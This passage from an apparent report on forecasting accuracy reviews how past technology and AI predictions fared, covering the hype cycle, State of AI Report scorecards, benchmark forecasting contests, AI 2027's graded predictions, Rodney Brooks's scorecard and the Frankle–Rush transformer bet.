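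Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their average Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

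Answering 50% for every item would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which a "great likelihood" could be as low as 65%. Answering 65% for every item would have scored 0.29, still slightly worse than answering 50%.

It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad hit rate. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so we can't tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. The judges also disagreed a lot about how many had come true, partly because some items were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

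### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much better record. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources, most of them from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. When the scientists disagreed, the grade usually reflected the prevailing view, with extra weight given to those who knew the field best.

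Kott and Perconti used a fairly lenient standard. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anybody in a technologically developed country had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, so one working prototype was enough. They had a good reason for this, since an army's decision to buy a weapon depends on politics as well as on the technology. But in terms of the four stages of availability, they were checking whether a technology had been demonstrated or was obtainable, which is easier to predict correctly than whether it would be in wide use.

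Their results also show how much the hit rate depends on the rule, because they scored the same 81 forecasts in several ways.

| What counts as correct | Forecasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than half true | 59 | 73% |
| At least half true | 66 | 81% |
| Researchers had made significant progress and were still working on it | 72 | 89% |

Under the last rule, a forecast of a working laser weapon can pass because people are still trying to build one. That may be good enough for deciding which research to fund, the use Kott and Perconti had in mind. Both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, so they had some interest in finding that such forecasts are useful.

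As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did best. The average grade was 0.87 for sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti calculated that a difference this large was unlikely to be due to chance.

### Short and long horizons

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy: the method and the time horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close to the predicted year, with a margin of 30% of the horizon on either side. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, this means between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti summarise the results:

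| Horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 38–39% |
| 11 years or more | 14% |

Forecasts of one to five years were right about as often as those of six to ten. Long-range forecasts did much worse, even though the allowed margin of error grew with the horizon. A two-year forecast had to be right to within about seven months, while a 20-year forecast could be six years off.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared a related report for the US Department of Defense in 2012. That report found that forecasts based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than forecasts based on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). Most predictions of another GPT-3 moment are opinions, though Barnett and colleagues did start from a measured quantity, the amount of computation used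 to train R1.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. If the 62% of short-horizon forecasts that missed also split evenly, 31% of the events happened before the margin began and 38% happened within it, so about 69% had happened by the time it ended. A forecast that something will happen "by 2027" is therefore much more likely to be right than a forecast that it will happen "in 2027".

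This probably explains part of the gap between Fye's 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%. If a weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 already existed by 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but under Fye's rule it would be wrong because the weapon came too early. Parente and Anderson-Parente, whose study Kott and Perconti also summarise, got 72% at a 30-year horizon. But half of the 18 forecasts they checked, all about mental health care, predicted that something would not happen, and such forecasts are often more likely to be right. The fairest comparison of horizons is within Fye's study, which applied the same rule to all of them.

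### One prediction, six hit rates

Suppose someone had predicted, on the day each of six techniques was demonstrated, that it would be "available to everyone in two years". Anyone judging these predictions would have to decide what "available" means and how to treat the date. The table uses the intervals given earlier for the six techniques, which are GPT-3, pretrained language models, face-swapping, image generation, step-by-step reasoning and CRISPR.

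| Meaning of "available" | Happened within 24 months | Happened 17 to 31 months later (Fye's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can get it | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Untrained people can use it | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| It is in wide use | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The same one-sentence forecast about the same six events has a hit rate of anywhere from 17% to 100%, depending on how it is judged. Fye's rule is more lenient about late arrivals, so it counts GPT-3's wide use at 30 months as a success. It is stricter about early arrivals, and five of the six techniques became obtainable too early to count. Even these figures depend on a lenient reading of the forecast's wording, because face-swapping counts as usable and in wide use only through the app Zao, which used preset clips.

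The best-known disagreement of this kind is over Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Dan Luu, a software engineer, traces the figure to a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the rate falls to 78%. An article repeating the claim cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, so Luu graded that list and found 7% correct.

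Some of the gap may come from differences between the two lists. Each figure also depends on one person's judgement, and Kurzweil was grading himself. Futurists who grade their own work tend to report high scores. Andy Hines, another futurist, estimated his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and wrote that Albright's results were like cold water in the face.

Luu also graded other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, while others, such as John Naisbitt, were too vague to score. Luu then added some people he remembered as having decent records. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. Because Luu chose them for their success, their scores don't show how common good forecasters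 are. Caplan's score also shows that a hit rate is a weak measure of skill, because anyone can raise it by predicting only safe things.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to judge the precise ones can be hard to find. He commissioned a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, from researchers who had already scored a large set of forecasts. The results were again hard to interpret, for some of the same reasons.

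### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, publishes what is probably the largest regular set of forecasts about when technologies will spread. In 1995 its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle, a curve of people's expectations of a technology over time. It has five phases:

1. An early breakthrough attracts attention (the technology trigger).
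2. Publicity pushes expectations above what the technology can do (the peak of inflated expectations).
3. Early users report problems and interest falls (the trough of disillusionment).
4. Some users work out what it is good for (the slope of enlightenment).
5. Mainstream adoption takes off (the plateau of productivity).

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve and give it a coloured label for how long they expect it to take to reach the plateau. The labels range from less than two years to more than ten, with another for technologies they expect to become obsolete first. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) reports that Gartner produces around 100 hype cycles a year, covering about 1,900 technologies.

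WTOP's *What Is the Gartner Hype Cycle?* (2023) reports that in August 2023 Gartner expected generative AI to reach the plateau in two to five years, and neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules, to take more than ten. The forecast for generative AI is correct if the technology reaches the plateau between August 2025 and August 2028. But in a press release, Gartner (2023) described the same forecast as the time until generative AI reaches "transformational benefit". A technology can be in mainstream use without having a transformational benefit, so anyone judging the forecast would have to choose which of the two to test.

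Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, couldn't find a review of how Hype Cycle forecasts had turned out, so he wrote one. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the opening. By his count, the yearly charts for emerging technologies had featured more than 200 technologies. Over 50 of them appeared in only one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, were on the charts early and then moved along the curve roughly as predicted. In a passage quoted by David Gerard, a critic of the cryptocurrency business, Mullany concludes that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

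A technology that disappears from the chart has not necessarily failed, since Gartner may have renamed it or dropped it to make room for another. Some successful technologies also never appeared in the early phases. Gerard notes that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment.

The first chart, in 1995, placed speech recognition close to maturity. A passage in the online discussion *Technology adoption swerve* (2017) calls this two decades too early, because computers matched human listeners around 2015 at the earliest. A more lenient test might be the sale of dictation programs for natural speech, which began in 1997.

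Other technologies remained a decade or more away as the years passed. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* quotes Mullany as saying that quantum computing was more than a decade off in 2000 and probably still was in 2016, and that connecting brains to computers was still at least a decade off. If he is correct about 2016, "more than ten years" was the right label for quantum computing in 2000. But the label has no upper limit, so it can be true every year and give a planner very little help.

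Scholars disagree about how well the curve fits. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) says that researchers had had little success verifying it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five phases. Gartner's analysts decide where a technology sits on the curve. They use share prices, media mentions and clients' questions, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. A test that relies on their placements therefore partly measures how consistently they apply their own model.

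Two estimates of how often technologies succeed are similar but measure different things. Dahlen (2025), in *The Fog of Technology*, says that 18% of the technologies on the hype cycle reach adoption, a typical one stays on it for only 1.5 years, and successful ones can take 11 years or more from inception. His article doesn't explain how he counted. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. That figure leaves out the many that spread without a period of disappointment, so the share that succeed must be higher.

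Gartner has also given different figures for how long the cycle takes. Its website says that innovations often pass through it in three to five years, while its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. The firm could be counting from different starting points, as happened with the birds and flowers of early image generation. Either figure would still give a forecaster a low base rate for a two-year prediction.

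### Too early or too late

The American futurist Roy Amara is credited with Amara's law, the rule that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The hype cycle is roughly a graph of this rule. If the rule applied to dates, short-range forecasts would mostly give dates that were too early, and long-range forecasts dates that were too late.

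Fye's finding that the two errors are equally common doesn't support the idea that forecasters are generally too optimistic. It doesn't refute Amara's law, though, because opposite biases at short and long horizons would cancel out in the total. A proper test would measure the direction of the errors separately for each horizon.

The long-range forecasts described above are mostly evidence against the law. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had not arrived after 33 years, so they overestimated long-run change. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted. Experts in the TechCast project predicted when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Kott and Perconti give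 the forecasts' average error as "+3/-1 years" at a ten-year horizon. If the plus sign means a late arrival, these forecasts were also too early more often than too late, or too early by a wider margin.

The better evidence for the law comes from technologies that nobody predicted. The scoring studies start from lists of forecasts, so they leave these technologies out, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their own work and of the field. Mullany found that most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 had not appeared on Gartner's charts at an early stage. People may well underestimate how much technology as a whole will change over 30 years while overestimating most of the inventions they name.

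Amara's law is also easier to believe in hindsight, because people usually illustrate it with successes such as the internet, which disappointed investors in 2000 and later changed most businesses. For human hibernation, by contrast, both the short-run and the long-run forecasts were too high. When a technique has just disappointed its users, nobody can know whether it will recover. Gerard makes the same objection to people who cite the hype cycle in defence of a failing product, since there is no evidence of a recovery during the trough. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some technologies never come out of the trough, and *The Economist* put the share at six in ten.

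## How short-range forecasts about AI methods have fared

The forecasts by Kahn, the Army's sources and Gartner covered technology of every kind, and many looked decades ahead. People who predict another GPT-3 moment usually look only a year or two ahead, and only at AI. They predict that a system will be able to do something, such as solve competition mathematics problems, or that many people will use a method or product. These two kinds of prediction are easily confused. Few people have written down dated predictions about AI and later checked them, but those who did left enough detail to compare the two kinds.

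### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event.

| Edition | Score, partials counting half | Hits | Partials | Misses | Forecasts graded |
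|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2019 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 69% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2021 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 45% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| All | 57% | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 |

The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count. The forecasters point out that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions describe unusual events and someone who predicted nothing unusual would score well. They don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

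The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives the wording of all 69 predictions, so they can be sorted by what had to happen for each to come true.

| What had to happen | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical result | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 68% |
| Use of a method or product | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 54% |
| A business, political or other event | 37 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 53% |

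Some forecasts could go in either of two rows, and with only 13 in the middle row, the gap between 68% and 54% could easily be chance. The forecasters' own analysis, which covers the editions up to 2024 and sorts by topic, reverses the order. Their "industry" forecasts, about adoption, products and company behaviour, scored 75%, and their research forecasts 63%. Deals and geopolitics are hard to predict within a year by either way of sorting. In the forecasters' analysis, investment and geopolitics each scored 38%.

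Two of the 13 forecasts about use needed only a single user to come true. One predicted that a large company outside the biggest technology firms would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning, and the other that a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects. Both were hits. Two others predicted no change. The forecast that self-driving cars would still be at the research stage was a hit, and the forecast that deep learning would still be dominant was a partial, because the authors weren't sure how to evaluate it.

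The other nine forecasts depended on reaching a large audience or a share of a market, and all five misses were among them. JAX, a programming framework for training neural networks, was predicted to grow from 1% to 5% of new code projects in a year, but it stayed below 1%. Another forecast was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents that shop for customers, and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. The authors could not establish that either had happened. Two forecasts of a hit video game built on generative AI also failed, as did one that Apple's research would speed up the use of AI on personal devices.

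### Grades and wording

The three hits in that group of nine are weaker than they look. One forecast was that generative audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023. It was counted as a hit because two companies each claimed more than a million users, but most users of audio tools are not developers. Another was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main American chart or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. The evidence given for that hit was a song that "already did this", which had come out six months before the forecast, and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

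The last of the three predictions was that an app or website made entirely by somebody with no coding ability would go viral. This is the closest the forecasters have come to predicting the stage at which untrained people succeed with a technique. Their example is Formula Bot, which drew 100,000 visitors overnight and was made with Bubble, a tool for building web applications without code. That is a fair example of going viral, but they give no date for it, and one success does not show how many other people tried and failed.

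Technical forecasts had the same problem. The 2021 edition predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best score on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, with a tenth of the parameters. The model counted as a hit had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53%, below the best score of 90.88%. The 2023 edition predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. A year later the authors broadened this to "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit, although they state in their grading rules that they never edit the original wording.

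Counting the audio, song, ImageNet and chip forecasts all as misses would lower the share of full hits from 48% to 42%. But the authors are sometimes stricter than they need to be. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought they could have given the 2024 edition 7 or 8 out of 10 instead of 5. Their self-grading seems honest on the whole, and they print their reasons, so readers can disagree with the grades.

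The forecasters say their misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

However, when a predicted event fails to happen, a yes-or-no forecast like these shows only that the forecaster was too optimistic, or at least too early. It can't show that the forecaster underestimated progress, because a prediction still counts as correct when progress far exceeds it. Finding out whether people underestimate AI requires numerical forecasts.

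### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The forecasters gave a central estimate and a range of scores with probabilities.

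The forecasters' central estimate for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had expected models to reach about that level (52%) in 2025, three years later, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high when he first saw it. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Their forecasts were more accurate for two benchmarks for recognising images and video, and one of those results was lower than forecast.

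Part of the error came from the contest's website. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* complained that the site limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he was fairly sure that 50.3% on MATH would still have been above his own 95th percentile.

The same discussion points to a better explanation, which is that the forecasters extended the trend for one method and a different method replaced it within the year. When they made their forecasts, the only results on MATH came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 with a few examples. Neither used step-by-step reasoning, which Google's researchers described five months later. Minerva, the Google model that reached 50.3%, wrote out its steps, had further training on mathematical text, and took the most common answer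 from many attempts.

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the June 2023 scores. This time the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He did well on both, since a result near the 50th percentile means the forecaster's central estimate was about right. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares him with other groups and concludes that the AI experts also did pretty well, whereas the year before, Steinhardt's impression was that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. By the time of these forecasts, everyone had seen the jump on MATH, which gave them a much better starting point.

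### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI systems had achieved gold-medal scores.

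The experts' forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters' good record of forecasting elections and wars evidently did not give them an advantage on this question.

More recent panels have made the same sort of error. The institute asked experts how well the best model would do in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14%, and GPT-5.2 has since scored 33%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because GPT-5.2 answered an earlier set of problems, but its score would have to fall by more than half to match the forecast.

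Even people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress have been too cautious in 2026. In *Planned Obsolescence's Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews their predictions from mid-January. By early March, their forecast for the length of software tasks that models could complete already seemed clearly too conservative. The forecaster also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. They decided in the summer that this prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

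### Scenarios for 2026 and 2027

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that tells a story of AI year by year. This was harder than listing predictions because each year had to follow from the one before. For 2023, the essay described intense hype about large language models and talk of AI assistants arriving soon. That fits the months after ChatGPT's release, which came more than a year after he wrote the essay.

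His dates for particular achievements were less accurate. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts in 2025. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022, so his date was about three years too late if that counts as expert play. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. If an assistant is a chatbot that very many people consult, that date was also about three years too late. But he had in mind a system that could also pursue goals, like today's agents, and by that definition his date looks much more accurate. The essay has no resolution criteria to settle which definition applies.

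In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario with far more numbers. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 50% meaning half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 65%. At that pace, a change that the scenario places 12 months after its start takes about 18 months. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to "more like 75%".

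The parts differ a lot from one another:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so models gained 2.5 points out of the 13 predicted.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.
- That company's valuation was to reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's got there in October.
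- The length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained a mistake.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The group got 65% by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of them concern computing power, and the group didn't want that subject to dominate. Both methods are defensible. The group chose its method after seeing the results, but that choice makes its own scenario look worse.

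AI 2027 also predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a meal or add up a budget, but that these would "struggle to get widespread usage" in 2025. The graders consider this correct, and the public mostly ignored such assistants that year. AI 2027 expected specialised coding agents to do much better. One of them, Claude Code, spread quickly among specialists, and by September 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year.

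Other forecasters made the same errors as AI 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88%, but it was 81%. They also predicted only about half the actual combined revenue of the leading AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project. One participant predicted that revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. That participant later suspected that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew nearly fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold, and part of the forecasters' error came from the data they were given.

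### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks concludes that the predictions held up well and that he was a little too optimistic overall.

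Many of Brooks's 2018 predictions about robots have done well so far. He wrote that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as bathing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He also wrote that none would carry parcels from a van into a house by then, except perhaps in a laboratory demonstration from 2025 onward. By mid-2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration of either, and he declared both predictions correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). His caution about the spread of technology was justified outside AI too. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

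Like Gartner's "more than ten years", a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" sets no latest date. It is a useful correction to hype but a poor test of whether the forecaster knows when something will arrive. Brooks sometimes added a latest date, which is much riskier. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it by 2018. He counts the prediction as fulfilled by language models in 2023, since the paper that introduced the transformer dates from 2017, but he says he had no idea it would be language models.

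However, the original prediction was for the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. Brooks describes them as having many more layers of the same kind of network that started the deep learning boom. He was right that something would sweep the field after 2023 and that its main idea already existed, but on a literal reading he was wrong that it would replace deep learning.

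Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to offer one already. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. He does so because Waymo's staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Waymo's cars do differ in this way from those people expected in 2018, but passengers still ride without a driver. A stricter judge might score the prediction as too pessimistic by several years.

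Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, reports a far better score in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He graded them himself, and he sums up the year in claims that leave plenty of room for judgement, such as that language models still aren't reliable. That can be true even while the models improve a great deal, so a high score on such claims is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

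### Whether the two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions

People may tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how fast everyone will use it. Mathematics scores surprised nearly everybody, while shopping agents and AI video games disappointed. Brooks gives a possible explanation in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, arguing that research and deployment run at very different speeds and that people who confuse them make badly wrong predictions.

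The forecasts that came with numbers do not show a clear split.

| Quantity | Kind | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Ability | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Ability | 57% | 68% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Ability | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Ability | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| JAX's share of new code projects, 2022 | Use | 5% | Under 1% | Too high |
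| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | Use | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| AI companies' combined revenue, 2025 | Use | About half the outcome | About $30.5 billion | Too low |

For 2025, forecasters overestimated the models' coding scores and underestimated the revenue from customers, the reverse of what one would expect. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since a few companies can spend heavily while most people spend nothing, but that much revenue would be hard to earn if nobody used the technique.

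The other cases don't settle whether the two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions. Ruder was right that specialists would take up pretrained language models within a year, Li was too early about perfect deepfakes for everybody, and OpenAI's staff expected too little of ChatGPT. The data are too thin to tell, since there are only seven numbers and the two SWE-bench forecasts cover the same benchmark in the same year. These are also only forecasts that somebody chose to review publicly, and most forecasts never get a published review.

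A narrower pattern fits the cases somewhat better. People overestimated particular uses they named in advance, such as shopping agents, a programming framework or a type of game, but underestimated total use, which also includes uses they had not thought of. By Mullany's count, Gartner's charts had a similar gap. If the pattern is real, a forecast that everyone will use a particular technique is riskier than a forecast that people will use AI much more, even when both come from the same optimism.

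### The wager on transformers

Forecasts about whether a method will stay dominant are rare, especially ones with a fixed date. The computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on one. The bet is at least four years old, because Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*) lists it in the notes to an October 2022 interview with Rush.

The terms are listed on *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold market on the bet. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, and Rush wins otherwise.

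Rush's side has a serious technical argument. A transformer's attention heads compare each token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons per head and one of 2,000 tokens about 2 million, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) survey alternatives such as state space models, which compress the preceding text into a summary of fixed size and update it with each token. For these models, doubling the text only doubles the work and doesn't increase the memory needed. However, they may lose details that a transformer could still look up. Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and a method that needs less computation in others.

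The record of earlier challengers to the transformer supports Frankle's side. According to a summary of an interview with him on Tubegraph, countless papers proposed small changes to the transformer and to BERT, but developers still train models close to the original design. He thinks its inventors happened to find a sweet spot. Developers also have less reason to look for a new design when they can improve models in other ways. One trader on Manifold stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to focus on reinforcement learning instead.

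With less than three months to go, Frankle is clearly ahead. In October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues wrote that transformers had dominated for seven years and asked only whether a challenge might come soon. Transformers remain the industry's standard design, though hybrids have become more common.

Forecasters still disagree about the odds. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters, while Manifold stood at 64% in April 2026. Manifold's probability should be at least as high, because its question covers "Transformer-like" models, which presumably include the "transformer models" in the Metaculus question. No alternative took over in the five months between the two dates, so the gap probably comes from the small number of participants and from doubt about how the judges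 will apply the terms.

The doubt is reasonable, because some designs are hard to classify. Kimi Linear, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one layer of full attention for every three of a kind that needs less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. Frankle could call it a transformer with some layers replaced, and Rush could call it mostly something else. Some people would even count a pure state space model as transformer-like, because its calculation can be rewritten as a simplified form of attention. By that standard, Rush could hardly have won, whatever researchers invented. The leading companies also publish few details of how they build their best models, so on 1 January the judges may know which model scores highest but not what design it uses.

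## Why predictions of rapid spread succeed or fail

Most explanations of why predictions of rapid spread fail point to something people still lack after researchers have shown that a technique works, such as manual skill, a daily use for it, or a workplace arranged to suit it. Almost any of these explanations sounds plausible in general terms, so they are easier to judge against one case in detail. Some only partly fit even a well-known case.

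### Skill that documents do not convey

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or judge by eye whether cells in a dish are healthy. If a technique depends on it, a language model trained on every manual may still be of little help to a beginner.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. In one group, 77 people could use language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks, three of which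 formed a core sequence. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used a model.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Subject experts and superforecasters overestimated how many beginners would finish the core sequence in both groups, and by much more in the group with models. They expected about 21 people to finish with a model and 9 without, but only 4 finished with a model and 5 without.

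With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could also have lowered the chance of success. People with models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

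Tacit knowledge explains only part of this result. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense if beginners needed to see the movements. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit skill, and participants did much better at it than predicted, even without a model. They struggled more with a task where the models often gave wrong answers, which beginners would have had trouble noticing. The trial is better evidence that benchmarks of expert questions overstate what novices can do with a model than that tacit knowledge holds novices back. It provides little evidence about models released since.

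### Rare failures that matter

Small error rates add up over a long task, as in the bank's 20-step complaint. A single serious failure can also matter, even when the technique works nearly every time.

Driverless cars are the standard example of predictions of rapid spread. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2013 Nissan promised to have several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

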